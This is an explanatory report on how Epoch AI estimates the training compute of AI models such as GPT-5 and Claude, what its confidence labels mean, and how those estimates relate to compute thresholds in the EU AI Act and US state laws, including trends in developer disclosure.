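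### GPT-5

Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before it. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5, released the month before, broke this pattern and used less than GPT-4.5.

Until new methods for training reasoning models appeared in late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch estimated, from limited data, that the new methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

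This shows that OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch says OpenAI didn't do so because it lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable training problems take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

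Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-5 used 100 times as much training compute as GPT-4. But the shortage of chips alone doesn't imply that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, because repeating GPT-4.5's run would have taken only 8 to 20 percent of OpenAI's GPUs.

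Epoch also estimated GPT-5's total training compute, with a median of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that reinforcement learning took between 10 and 200 percent as much compute as pretraining, so the total could be 1.1 to 3 times the pretraining compute. If reinforcement learning took 45 percent as much, the geometric mean of 10 and 200 percent, a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 3.5 × 10^25 for pretraining. This is plausible if GPT-5 shares GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis reported, since Epoch puts GPT-4o between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

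How strongly this supports the ranking depends on which figure for GPT-4.5 is right. GPT-5's median is only 22 percent below the imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and imputation is typically off by much more than that. With 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, GPT-5 would exceed the imputed figure if reinforcement learning used more than about 85 percent as much compute as pretraining, which is well within Epoch's range. It would exceed the low end of the chip-based range for GPT-4.5 only if reinforcement learning used more than about 250 percent as much compute as pretraining, which is outside Epoch's range.

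The ranking is therefore likely but not certain, and it depends mainly on the evidence about the Arizona cluster. Combining the top of GPT-4o's range with the highest share for reinforcement learning would give GPT-5 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the low end for GPT-4.5. The ranking would reverse only if both estimates were wrong by a lot, in opposite directions. The median is much less certain than the ranking, because no public evidence narrows the share for reinforcement learning to less than a twentyfold range.

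Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 because it thought the gains from scaling up post-training alone would soon run out. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, but testing the prediction would require the kind of detail that OpenAI stopped publishing with GPT-4.

### The leading models of 2026

The usual methods no longer work for most of the leading models. Epoch AI tracks these models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 set new records on the index in the first half of 2026. All four are reasoning models, so under Epoch's rules their scores can't be used to impute training compute. A separate curve for reasoning models would not help much, because they differ widely in the share of compute used for reinforcement learning.

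In a note to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, Epoch acknowledges that it has limited data for closed frontier models after early 2025. It knows far more about the companies than about their models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that includes serving customers and running experiments as well as training. Anthropic said in December that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 FLOP, which gives an upper limit for those models but no figure for any of them. The entries for the four record-setting models are therefore probably blank or based on rough guesses about hardware.

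When a model's compute estimate is blank, other fields can still give some information. DataHub lists fields for a lower and an upper bound, and flags for models that Epoch estimates used, or thinks may have used, more than 10^25 FLOP.

Operation counting still works for models whose developers publish their size and data, such as Solar Open 2. Many of these models can be downloaded. For Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens of pretraining adds 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of the best-documented models of 2026 are not among the most capable.

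This makes the top of the database hard to interpret. A page for automated readers that Epoch AI updated around September 2026 still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Parts of the page are out of date, including its count of models, but the claim fits the lack of data on newer ones. Grok 4 may only be the largest run that outsiders could estimate. Its developer, xAI, trains in a well-known data center in Memphis, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, often talks about the hardware. Epoch AI based its estimate for the earlier Grok-3 on the training time, the available chips and statements from xAI and Musk.

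The gaps also affect forecasts. When Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, counting only those whose compute it can estimate. If the database ends up with far fewer, developers may have trained fewer large models or disclosed less about them. The interactive graph doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because it includes only models with estimates.

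## What the confidence labels mean and how to use them against a legal threshold

Epoch AI uses one of three labels to mark how uncertain an entry is. It defines each label as a 90 percent interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Label | Distance from the estimate | Interval for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
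| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 |

The documentation gives the Confident range as "±3x", which means dividing and multiplying the estimate by 3, not adding and subtracting. The top of the interval is therefore 9 times the bottom for Confident, 100 times for Likely, and almost 1,000 times for Speculative.

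On the page with the interactive graph, Epoch AI describes Confident records as accurate within a factor of 3 but leaves out the 90 percent qualifier, which makes the range sound like a guarantee. The graph also puts a question mark only on Speculative models, so a Likely model looks as precise as a Confident one.

### How staff choose a label

Epoch's staff consider which parts of an estimate are uncertain and how much each could change the result. An entry is Confident if the developer states the compute, the model's size and the amount of data, or if it gives every input to the hardware method, including the number format and utilization. Epoch still treats an estimate as Confident if its only guess is a small one, such as the utilization.

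Larger gaps lower the label. MedBERT's entry is Likely rather than Confident because of the fourfold uncertainty about its chip speed. Speculative is mainly for estimates, such as GPT-4's, that rest on plausible ranges for unreported inputs.

Three fixed ranges can't fit every case well. If MedBERT's estimate assumes tensor cores, the true figure could be four times lower but probably not four times higher, yet the interval extends equally far in both directions. GPT-4's interval extends from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its lower end is less than Meta used for Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model released four months later. If the leaked chip count is right, GPT-4's true figure is probably between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

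Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and says the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The estimate is labeled Speculative, which implies a range from 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27. The notes in a model's entry may give a much narrower range than the label, so when looking up a single model, it helps to read them before relying on the label.

### Labels from before June 2024

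The labels used to describe the quality of the inputs, with no numerical range. In its 2024 database guide, Epoch AI defined them as follows:

- Confident: sources reported all the inputs, and Epoch made no significant assumptions.
- Likely: Epoch assumed some inputs, such as the dataset size or training time, but had most of the key information and could easily compare the model with similar ones.
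- Speculative: the estimate used several assumptions that could be wrong.

The guide also had two labels for problem entries, "Unverified" for those awaiting review and "Wrong" for those with known mistakes.

On June 19, 2024, Epoch AI redefined the labels as 90 percent intervals. Neither the changelog nor the current documentation mentions relabeling older entries. Epoch listed more than 800 notable models that year, so hundreds of entries could still have labels from the old system.

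An entry labeled under the old definitions might get a higher or lower label under the new ones. Under the old definitions, an assumed training time could make an entry Likely even if the assumption could change the result by only 50 percent. That entry would now be Confident. But the old definition of Likely also set no limit on the size of an error, so an entry might have been labeled Likely even if a single assumption could be wrong by a factor of 20. Epoch must have used the new definitions for models released after June 19, 2024. For older models, readers can only tell from the notes whether the label fits the current range.

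### One label for three numbers

Each entry has one confidence label covering training compute, parameters and dataset size. The label reflects the most uncertain of the three, ignoring any that are blank, so readers can easily mistake uncertainty about parameters or dataset size for uncertainty about compute.

According to Epoch AI, 3,535 of the 3,731 entries (95 percent) have a value in the label field, but only 1,429 (38 percent) have a compute figure. At least 2,106 labeled entries therefore have no compute figure. A model can be labeled Confident because its developer published the number of parameters, even if its compute is unknown. The label field can also hold values other than the three confidence levels, so some of the 3,535 may not have a numerical interval. The share of Confident entries in the whole database is a poor measure of the quality of the compute data, so a researcher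 should select the entries with a compute figure before looking at their labels.

For these entries, the label can make compute look less certain than it is. If a developer reports its training compute but not the number of parameters, and Epoch can estimate the parameters only within a factor of 10, the label would be Likely even though the compute figure comes from the developer. The label shouldn't make compute look more certain than it is, because when compute is the least certain number, it determines the label. Keeping only Confident entries is therefore safe for a study of compute, but it excludes some good figures.

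Epoch AI notes that training compute is usually more uncertain than the number of parameters or tokens. This follows from the formula 6ND, which multiplies those two numbers. If each is known within a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, their product is known only within a factor of 4.7. The compute estimate would then be labeled Likely, even though both inputs would qualify as Confident.

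### Whether the intervals are accurate

If the labels are well calibrated, about 90 percent of true values fall inside their intervals. Neither Epoch nor anyone else appears to have published a test of this. The old guide describes periodic spot checks in which reviewers look for values that seem blatantly wrong. These checks can catch mistakes in an entry, but they don't measure how often the true value falls inside the interval.

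Epoch AI's check of benchmark imputation is the closest thing to a test of the labels. Two of the seven estimates were wrong by more than a factor of 3, and none by more than a factor of 5. This suggests that imputed figures fit the Likely label but not the Confident one, although seven results are too few to check a 90 percent interval.

Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's main reinforcement learning stage was about 9 to 30 times too high, judging by the chip-hours DeepSeek later reported. Only a Speculative interval would have been wide enough to cover the error. But the error would raise the estimate of the model's total compute by less than 20 percent, because pretraining accounts for nearly all of that total.

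A proper test would use models whose developers disclosed their compute, or enough to calculate it, after Epoch had already made an estimate. It would have these steps:

1. Find each model's estimate and label in a copy of the database from before the disclosure. Epoch may since have replaced the estimate, but the guide mentions automatic monthly backups.
2. Adjust the developer's figure, if necessary, so that both cover the same stages of training.
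3. For each label, count how often the true value falls inside the interval.
4. Count the misses above and below separately. If the estimates are unbiased, about 5 percent of true values should lie on each side.

The test would need many models. With 50 Likely entries and perfect calibration, between 41 and 49 would usually fall inside the interval. If the true rate were only 80 percent, there would still be a more than 40 percent chance of at least 41 falling inside.

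It would also have to leave out figures that came directly from developers. Suppose half of all Confident entries are copied from a paper and essentially exact, and Epoch's intervals for the other half contain the truth only 80 percent of the time. The label would pass with an overall score of 90 percent, even though the figures Epoch had to estimate would fail as a group.

Developers that eventually disclose their compute may also differ from those that never do. Epoch could partly address this by having staff estimate the compute of well-documented models using only the kind of evidence available for closed ones, such as test scores and news reports. Staff would assign a confidence label to each estimate before seeing the full documentation.

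### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this level matches the most advanced models in capability and could pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties. Its guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

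California, in SB 53, and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), the same number President Biden's executive order used. Some proposals would set a lower US threshold, including one from Anthropic for 10^25 FLOP (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, from the Chinese technology site IT之家).

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | In use |
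| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York's law | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted |
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 FLOP | No longer in force |
| Anthropic's proposal for large developers | 10^25 FLOP | Proposed |

Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should be used only as a first filter to select models for closer evaluation, which should then be used to decide what safety measures each model needs. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but consider the exact method unimportant because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. This makes sense for a regulator watching the whole field, since a twofold error is only about six months of growth, but the same error determines whether the duties apply to a developer close to the threshold.

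An entry in Epoch's database has no legal force. The developer has to calculate its model's training compute itself, using the law's definition of training, which can differ from Epoch's. But a regulator or journalist can use an entry to judge whether a model is likely to be above a threshold.

### The chance that a model is over the line

A label can be turned into a probability with one further assumption, that errors are log-normal. This means that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the estimate, so being twice too high is as likely as being twice too low. With *E* as the estimate, *T* as the threshold and *f* as the label's factor (3, 10 or 31), the chance that the true value is above the threshold is:

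P = 1 − Φ(1.645 × log(T/E) / log(f))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above the middle. The number 1.645 appears because 90 percent of the curve is within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is twice a Confident estimate of 5 × 10^25, and the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so one standard deviation is 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.290. The threshold is therefore 1.04 standard deviations above the estimate, and 15 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation gives 31 percent if the label is Likely and 37 percent if it is Speculative.

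| Estimate | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | under 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 1 × 10^26 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 1 × 10^27 | over 99.9% | 95% | 86% |

The table works for other thresholds too. For the EU's 10^25, divide every estimate in the first column by ten.

A less certain label moves the probability that a model exceeds the threshold closer to 50 percent, whether its estimate is above or below the threshold. For a Speculative estimate near the threshold, the probability is little different from 50 percent. For a 95 percent chance that a model exceeds the threshold, its estimate must be 3 times the threshold if labeled Confident, 10 times if Likely and 31 times if Speculative. At the EU's threshold, a Speculative model would need an estimate of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than every figure in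 Epoch's mid-2025 list except Grok-3's.

A regulator that is only deciding which developers to question can accept a much lower probability. If it asked about every model with at least a 10 percent chance of being above 10^25 FLOP, the minimum estimate for inclusion would be 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models labeled Confident, 1.7 × 10^24 for Likely and 7 × 10^23 for Speculative.

These probabilities depend on the shape of the error curve, which Epoch doesn't specify. If all values within a fixed logarithmic distance of the estimate were equally likely on that scale, the chances for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 would be 22, 36 and 41 percent instead of 15, 31 and 37.

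The chances depend even more on whether the interval already accounts for smaller models being more common. In 2025, Epoch counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP but only 33 above 10^25, so the number fell by about a factor of 3 with each tenfold increase in compute. If the interval covers only the error of the estimation method, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Correcting for this reduces the chances to roughly 9, 12 and 8 percent. The correction is largest for Speculative entries because the evidence about those models is weakest.

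Epoch's documentation describes the ranges as confidence intervals for the estimated values, which fits either reading. If staff weigh everything they know about a model when they choose a label, the first set of numbers is better. A purely mechanical estimate, such as one from test scores alone, may need the correction.

Specific evidence about a model should outweigh its label. Epoch's imputed figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which as a Likely estimate would mean a 37 percent chance of exceeding 10^26. But the evidence about OpenAI's chips implies at least 1.2 × 10^26, so the true chance is probably well above half. For GPT-4, a Speculative label implies only a 64 percent chance of exceeding the EU's threshold, but the leaked details put the model above that threshold even with cautious assumptions about utilization.

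### The margin for developers

The European Commission's guidelines are much stricter about a developer's own calculation. Developers can use any method, but the true figure must, in their best judgment, be within 30 percent of the estimate they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The Commission doesn't attach a probability to this range, so it isn't quite the same kind of range as Epoch's, but the two still differ greatly in size. The next table lists the estimates whose ranges include 10^25 FLOP, which leaves it unclear whether those models are above the threshold.

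| Type of estimate | Unclear between |
|---|---|
| Developer's, within 30 percent | 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Epoch's, Confident | 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch's, Likely | 1 × 10^24 and 1 × 10^26 |
| Epoch's, Speculative | 3.2 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^26 |

Even a routine guess about utilization can introduce an error larger than the Commission's margin. The guidelines give the example of a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent, the low end of Epoch's usual range, the result would be 40 percent lower. Epoch would call either estimate Confident. A developer doesn't need to guess because it can measure its utilization, but outsiders who meet the Commission's standard usually meet it by counting operations from published numbers.

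The margin also leaves developers with some doubt. A developer that calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. For a model at the threshold, rounding alone can matter. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and the EU's presumption applies only to models above 10^25, so we can't tell from the published figure whether the presumption applies.

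### Counting models above a threshold

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses a different set of labels. Of its 33 models, 9 are "High-precision", 14 are "Low-precision" and 10 are "Speculative". The page doesn't define these terms, and they don't match the database's labels exactly. GPT-4 is Low-precision on the list, but the documentation uses it as an example of a Speculative entry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also Low-precision, although Epoch gives it a range of only a factor of 3 in each direction.

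Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 13 exceed the threshold by less than a factor of 3, so even a Confident label would leave some doubt about each of them. If Low-precision means roughly the same as Likely, the formula above implies that about 10 of the 14 Low-precision models are above the threshold. Some of the 22 models that Epoch left off the list but couldn't rule out are probably above it too. The total may therefore be about right even if several models are misclassified.

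If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one estimate gives no information about the others, probably between 7 and 13 of the 14 models are truly above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But most of the 14 estimates come from test scores, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. If all 14 were 2.5 times too high, only 6 of the models would be above the threshold.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. If Grok-3's "High-precision" label means something like "Confident", Grok-3 is almost certainly above the threshold. Claude Opus 4's "Speculative" label implies only a 58 percent probability that it is above the threshold.

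*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds that catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim and Epoch's Jaime Sevilla helped write the study for the Commission's research center. By mid-2025, the EU's threshold already covered more models than that. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered 12 of the 25 models with compute figures and up to 8 of those without, which fits the recommendation. But Epoch's data isn't precise enough to identify those 12 reliably, because many of the estimates are close to that threshold too.

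### Why trends are more certain than entries

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. That interval is far narrower than the one for a single Confident entry, because the trend is fitted to many estimates whose independent errors largely cancel.

Suppose a researcher fits a line to 100 Likely estimates spread evenly over ten years. Each estimate can be wrong by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, they add only about 8 percent uncertainty to the yearly growth factor, so a true factor of 5 would usually come out between 4.6 and 5.4. Real differences between models add more uncertainty that doesn't come from Epoch's estimates.

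Adding more models doesn't cancel errors that their estimates share. Several of Epoch's practices can cause shared errors, including using one typical utilization for many models, imputing compute from the same set of reference models, and estimating one model's compute from another's. For example, Epoch's reasoning about Claude Opus 4 starts from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an error in the earlier estimate could carry over to the later one.

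A shared error that stays the same over time moves the whole trend line up or down without changing the growth rate. If every estimate is double the true value, growth still looks fivefold a year, but models seem to reach a given threshold about five months earlier than they do. If the error instead grows, so that accurate estimates gradually become double the true value, a true annual growth factor of 5 looks like 5.4 when the change takes ten years and 6.3 when it takes three. A growth rate measured over the past few years is therefore more vulnerable to a changing error than one measured over a decade, especially since Epoch has had to rely more on indirect evidence for recent models.

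Unlike trends, sums of many uncertain compute estimates tend to be too low, even if half the estimates are too high. If a figure is ten times too low, it leaves out far more FLOP than it would add if it were ten times too high. With log-normal errors, the true value averages 2.7 times the estimate for Likely figures and 1.25 times for Confident ones.

### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

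In an earlier study of large-scale models, Epoch AI expected the leading models to pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The first model in its data to do so was Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) then projected how many notable models would exceed that level under three scenarios.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
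|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run each year from spending, chip performance per dollar and training length. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one in roughly the same pattern as since 2010, with some adjustment for how many developers stay near the top. Finally, it projected the number of models released each year and counted those above the threshold. The pattern differs a lot between years, and using an unusual year's pattern can change the count by up to a factor of two. Errors in individual entries also distort the pattern by making models look more spread out than they are.

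The forecast counts training runs, not products, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. A law that counts each released version separately would cover more models. The forecast also includes only notable models with a compute estimate. This makes little difference at the highest levels of compute but a large one at lower levels. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP at the time, only 84 met both conditions.

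Epoch concludes that a fixed threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, so regulators would need either more staff or a higher threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold as technology develops, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because training a model with the same abilities takes less compute each year. Evidence that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or a growing number of small developers having to comply, would be reasons to raise it.

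## How far the estimates depend on what developers disclose

Almost every compute estimate starts from something the developer published or accidentally revealed. Epoch AI's *Records* page lists how many of 3,731 models have a value for each input.

| Input | Models | Share | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% | Operation counting |
| Epochs | 809 | 22% | Operation counting |
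| Batch size | 251 | 7% | Operation counting |
| Chip type | 1,199 | 32% | Hardware method |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% | Hardware method |
| Training time | 558 | 15% | Hardware method |
| Model utilization (MFU) | 63 | 2% | Hardware method |
| Hardware utilization (HFU) | 25 | 1% | Hardware method |

The hardware method needs several of these inputs at once. At most 558 models have both a chip count and a training time, and at most 88 have a utilization figure of either kind. For models without a utilization figure, a hardware estimate depends on one that Epoch assumed.

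Parameter counts are much easier to find, but operation counting also requires the amount of training data. At least 948 models have a parameter count but no compute figure, probably in many cases because nobody outside the developer knows how much data it used. The page doesn't list how many models have a known dataset size.

A field in Epoch's database can be blank even when the developer disclosed the information, since Epoch's staff may not have looked for it or recorded it. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues found some sign of the chips used for nearly 60 percent of the popular Hugging Face models they searched, almost twice the share in Epoch's database. The two collections contain different models, but Epoch could probably fill some of its blanks from public documents.

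### Where one model's inputs come from

When papers don't clearly report training compute, model size or dataset size, Epoch AI estimates them, so a value in its data may not have come from the developer. Even the entry for Llama 2 70B, which Epoch calls one of the best-documented recent models, mixes published numbers with derived ones.

Meta published the number of parameters and tokens, the type of chip, and the 1,720,320 chip-hours used for this version of the model. The chip's peak speed comes from NVIDIA. In its notes, Epoch combines the chip-hours and peak speed with an assumed utilization of 40 percent to get a hardware estimate of 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

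The entry's utilization field contains a different number, 0.4191975017, which was apparently calculated from Epoch's own compute estimate rather than measured. At their peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, Meta's chips could have done 1.93 × 10^24 FLOP in the published hours. Dividing 8.1 × 10^23, a figure midway between Epoch's two estimates, by that amount gives the same ten digits. A reader who used this utilization to check the compute figure would therefore get the same figure back.

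The chip count and training time also look approximate. The entry lists 1,000 chips running for 1,728 hours, or exactly 72 days. Multiplying the chips by the hours gives a total within half a percent of Meta's chip-hours, so Epoch may have chosen a round number of chips and calculated the time from it. The coverage figures are therefore upper limits on how many values in the database come directly from developers.

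### What missing models do to trends

If developers say least about their largest models, the database will underestimate how fast the compute used in the largest training runs is growing. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year for three years, or 125-fold in total. At the start, outsiders can estimate the largest run, but by the end the largest run they can estimate is a tenth the size of the actual largest. Their estimates will show growth of 12.5-fold, or 2.3-fold a year.

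The measured growth rate falls only because the gap widens. A constant tenfold gap would leave the rate unchanged, though each level of compute would seem to have been reached more than a year later than it was.

Epoch defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute, so a model with no compute figure can't qualify, and a smaller one takes its place. Trends for frontier models are therefore based on a mix of the largest models and smaller, better-documented ones, and the mix changes as companies become more or less open.

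Grok 4's training run was still the largest known 14 months after the model's release. If growth had continued at fivefold a year, the largest run would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then, more than six times Grok 4's total.

Filling the gap by assuming that growth continued would make the data show continued growth whether or not it happened. The assumption could also produce wrong estimates for individual models. Anthropic hasn't published compute totals for its leading models, but it says most of those it released in 2026 used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Secrecy may therefore be only part of the reason if the database ends up with far fewer models above 10^26 FLOP than Epoch AI projected.

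### How disclosure has changed

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size, number of training tokens and total training compute. Three years later it withheld all three for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google made a similar change between its language models PaLM and PaLM 2. Developers that let others download their models have generally continued to publish more.

| Date | Model or models | What the developer disclosed |
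|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Size, tokens and total compute |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Size, tokens, chips and utilization |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | None of these |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | No model size |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Size, tokens, total compute and utilization |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Size, tokens and chip-hours |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A rough cost and an upper limit on compute |
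| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Total size, with active parameters in a later report |
| November 2026 | 13 OpenAI models | Pretraining loss |
| December 2026 | Anthropic's models | Pretraining loss, and an upper limit on compute for most 2026 releases |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the companies and the criteria between editions, so the fall doesn't exactly measure a change in companies' behavior. But they named training compute as one of the subjects companies were most secretive about.

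In 2023, Epoch staff urged machine learning researchers and engineers to report their compute consistently in *Please Report Your Compute*, and provided an online calculator to make this easier. They argued that the figures would help forecast new abilities, give regulators something concrete to base rules on, and show how much progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms.

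OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs, better algorithms or better data could each cause such an acceleration. Outsiders could begin to separate these causes if they had a compute figure for each of the 13 models.

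Appealing to researchers does little when their employers see compute as a trade secret. Leading labs usually keep it private for competitive reasons, according to IT之家. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Anthropic gave a similar reason two weeks later. Both companies now publish more than they did a year ago, but neither has published a compute total for any of its leading 2026 models.

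### What developers must tell regulators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes training time and compute. The Commission's AI Office can demand to see it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

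This documentation isn't public, and officials have to protect trade secrets. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission's template asks for amounts only in broad ranges. The act also tells the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being on the list would suggest that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but wouldn't prove it, because the Commission can also designate models trained with less.

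California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to include the model's total training compute. The law covers only models above 10^26 FLOP, so a report published to comply with it implies that the model passed this threshold. Companies also publish such reports voluntarily, though, so a report alone is weak evidence that the model passed it.

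President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, but not to the public. Regulators may therefore know the compute of some models that Epoch can only estimate, but those figures don't improve the database unless somebody publishes them.

### How a false figure could come to light

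Epoch normally enters a developer's own compute figure as reported, so a false figure would make the entry wrong, and the entry might still be labeled "Confident".

Outsiders are more likely to catch a developer that overstates its training compute than one that understates it. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s says it used all of them for 90 days to do 10^27 FLOP. That would require 130 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, which is impossible. With 8-bit numbers, it would require 65 percent of peak speed, which is far enough above the usual range to attract suspicion.

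Suppose the same company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^25. Its chips could easily have done the smaller amount, so the chip count is consistent with the report. The model's test scores may look too good for 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company can say that it has better algorithms. The reported figure is too low by a factor of 2.2, which was also the average error when Epoch tested benchmark imputation, so test scores alone couldn't show that the report is false.

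If a developer publishes a model, anyone who downloads it can count its parameters and work out how many are active, but the files don't record how many tokens the developer trained it on. A developer that wanted to understate its compute could still give a false token count.

The strongest evidence would come from inside the company, such as training logs, invoices or employee testimony. Regulators can request some of this, and the AI Act allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to employees', according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosure. They mainly test unreleased models, but could also use this access to check a compute figure against internal records.

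A developer can also mislead without stating anything false. It can report only the pretraining compute for a model that was also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, or give an upper limit that covers most of its models but not the most interesting ones. Epoch's staff can correct for this only if they know what the developer left out.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, two of Anthropic's founders published the first broad statement about the compute behind its recent models. Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that outsiders had often overestimated the compute Anthropic needed. Jared Kaplan's longer article on Anthropic's website has a similar passage, which adds that "in many cases they used considerably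 less."

The limit includes post-training, as backslashN reported, but Anthropic gave no figures for individual models and no list of those below the limit. It also didn't explain its counting method in enough detail to settle several questions:

- Reused training. If Anthropic counts only new training, a model built on an earlier checkpoint could be below 10^26 FLOP by Anthropic's method and above it by Epoch's.
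- Synthetic data. Kaplan names experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as major uses of Anthropic's compute. The confirmation about post-training doesn't show whether the limit covers writing synthetic data.
- Releases and training runs. Several releases can share one base model. "Most" models could therefore mean many versions of a few smaller models, with the company's largest training run outside the statement.

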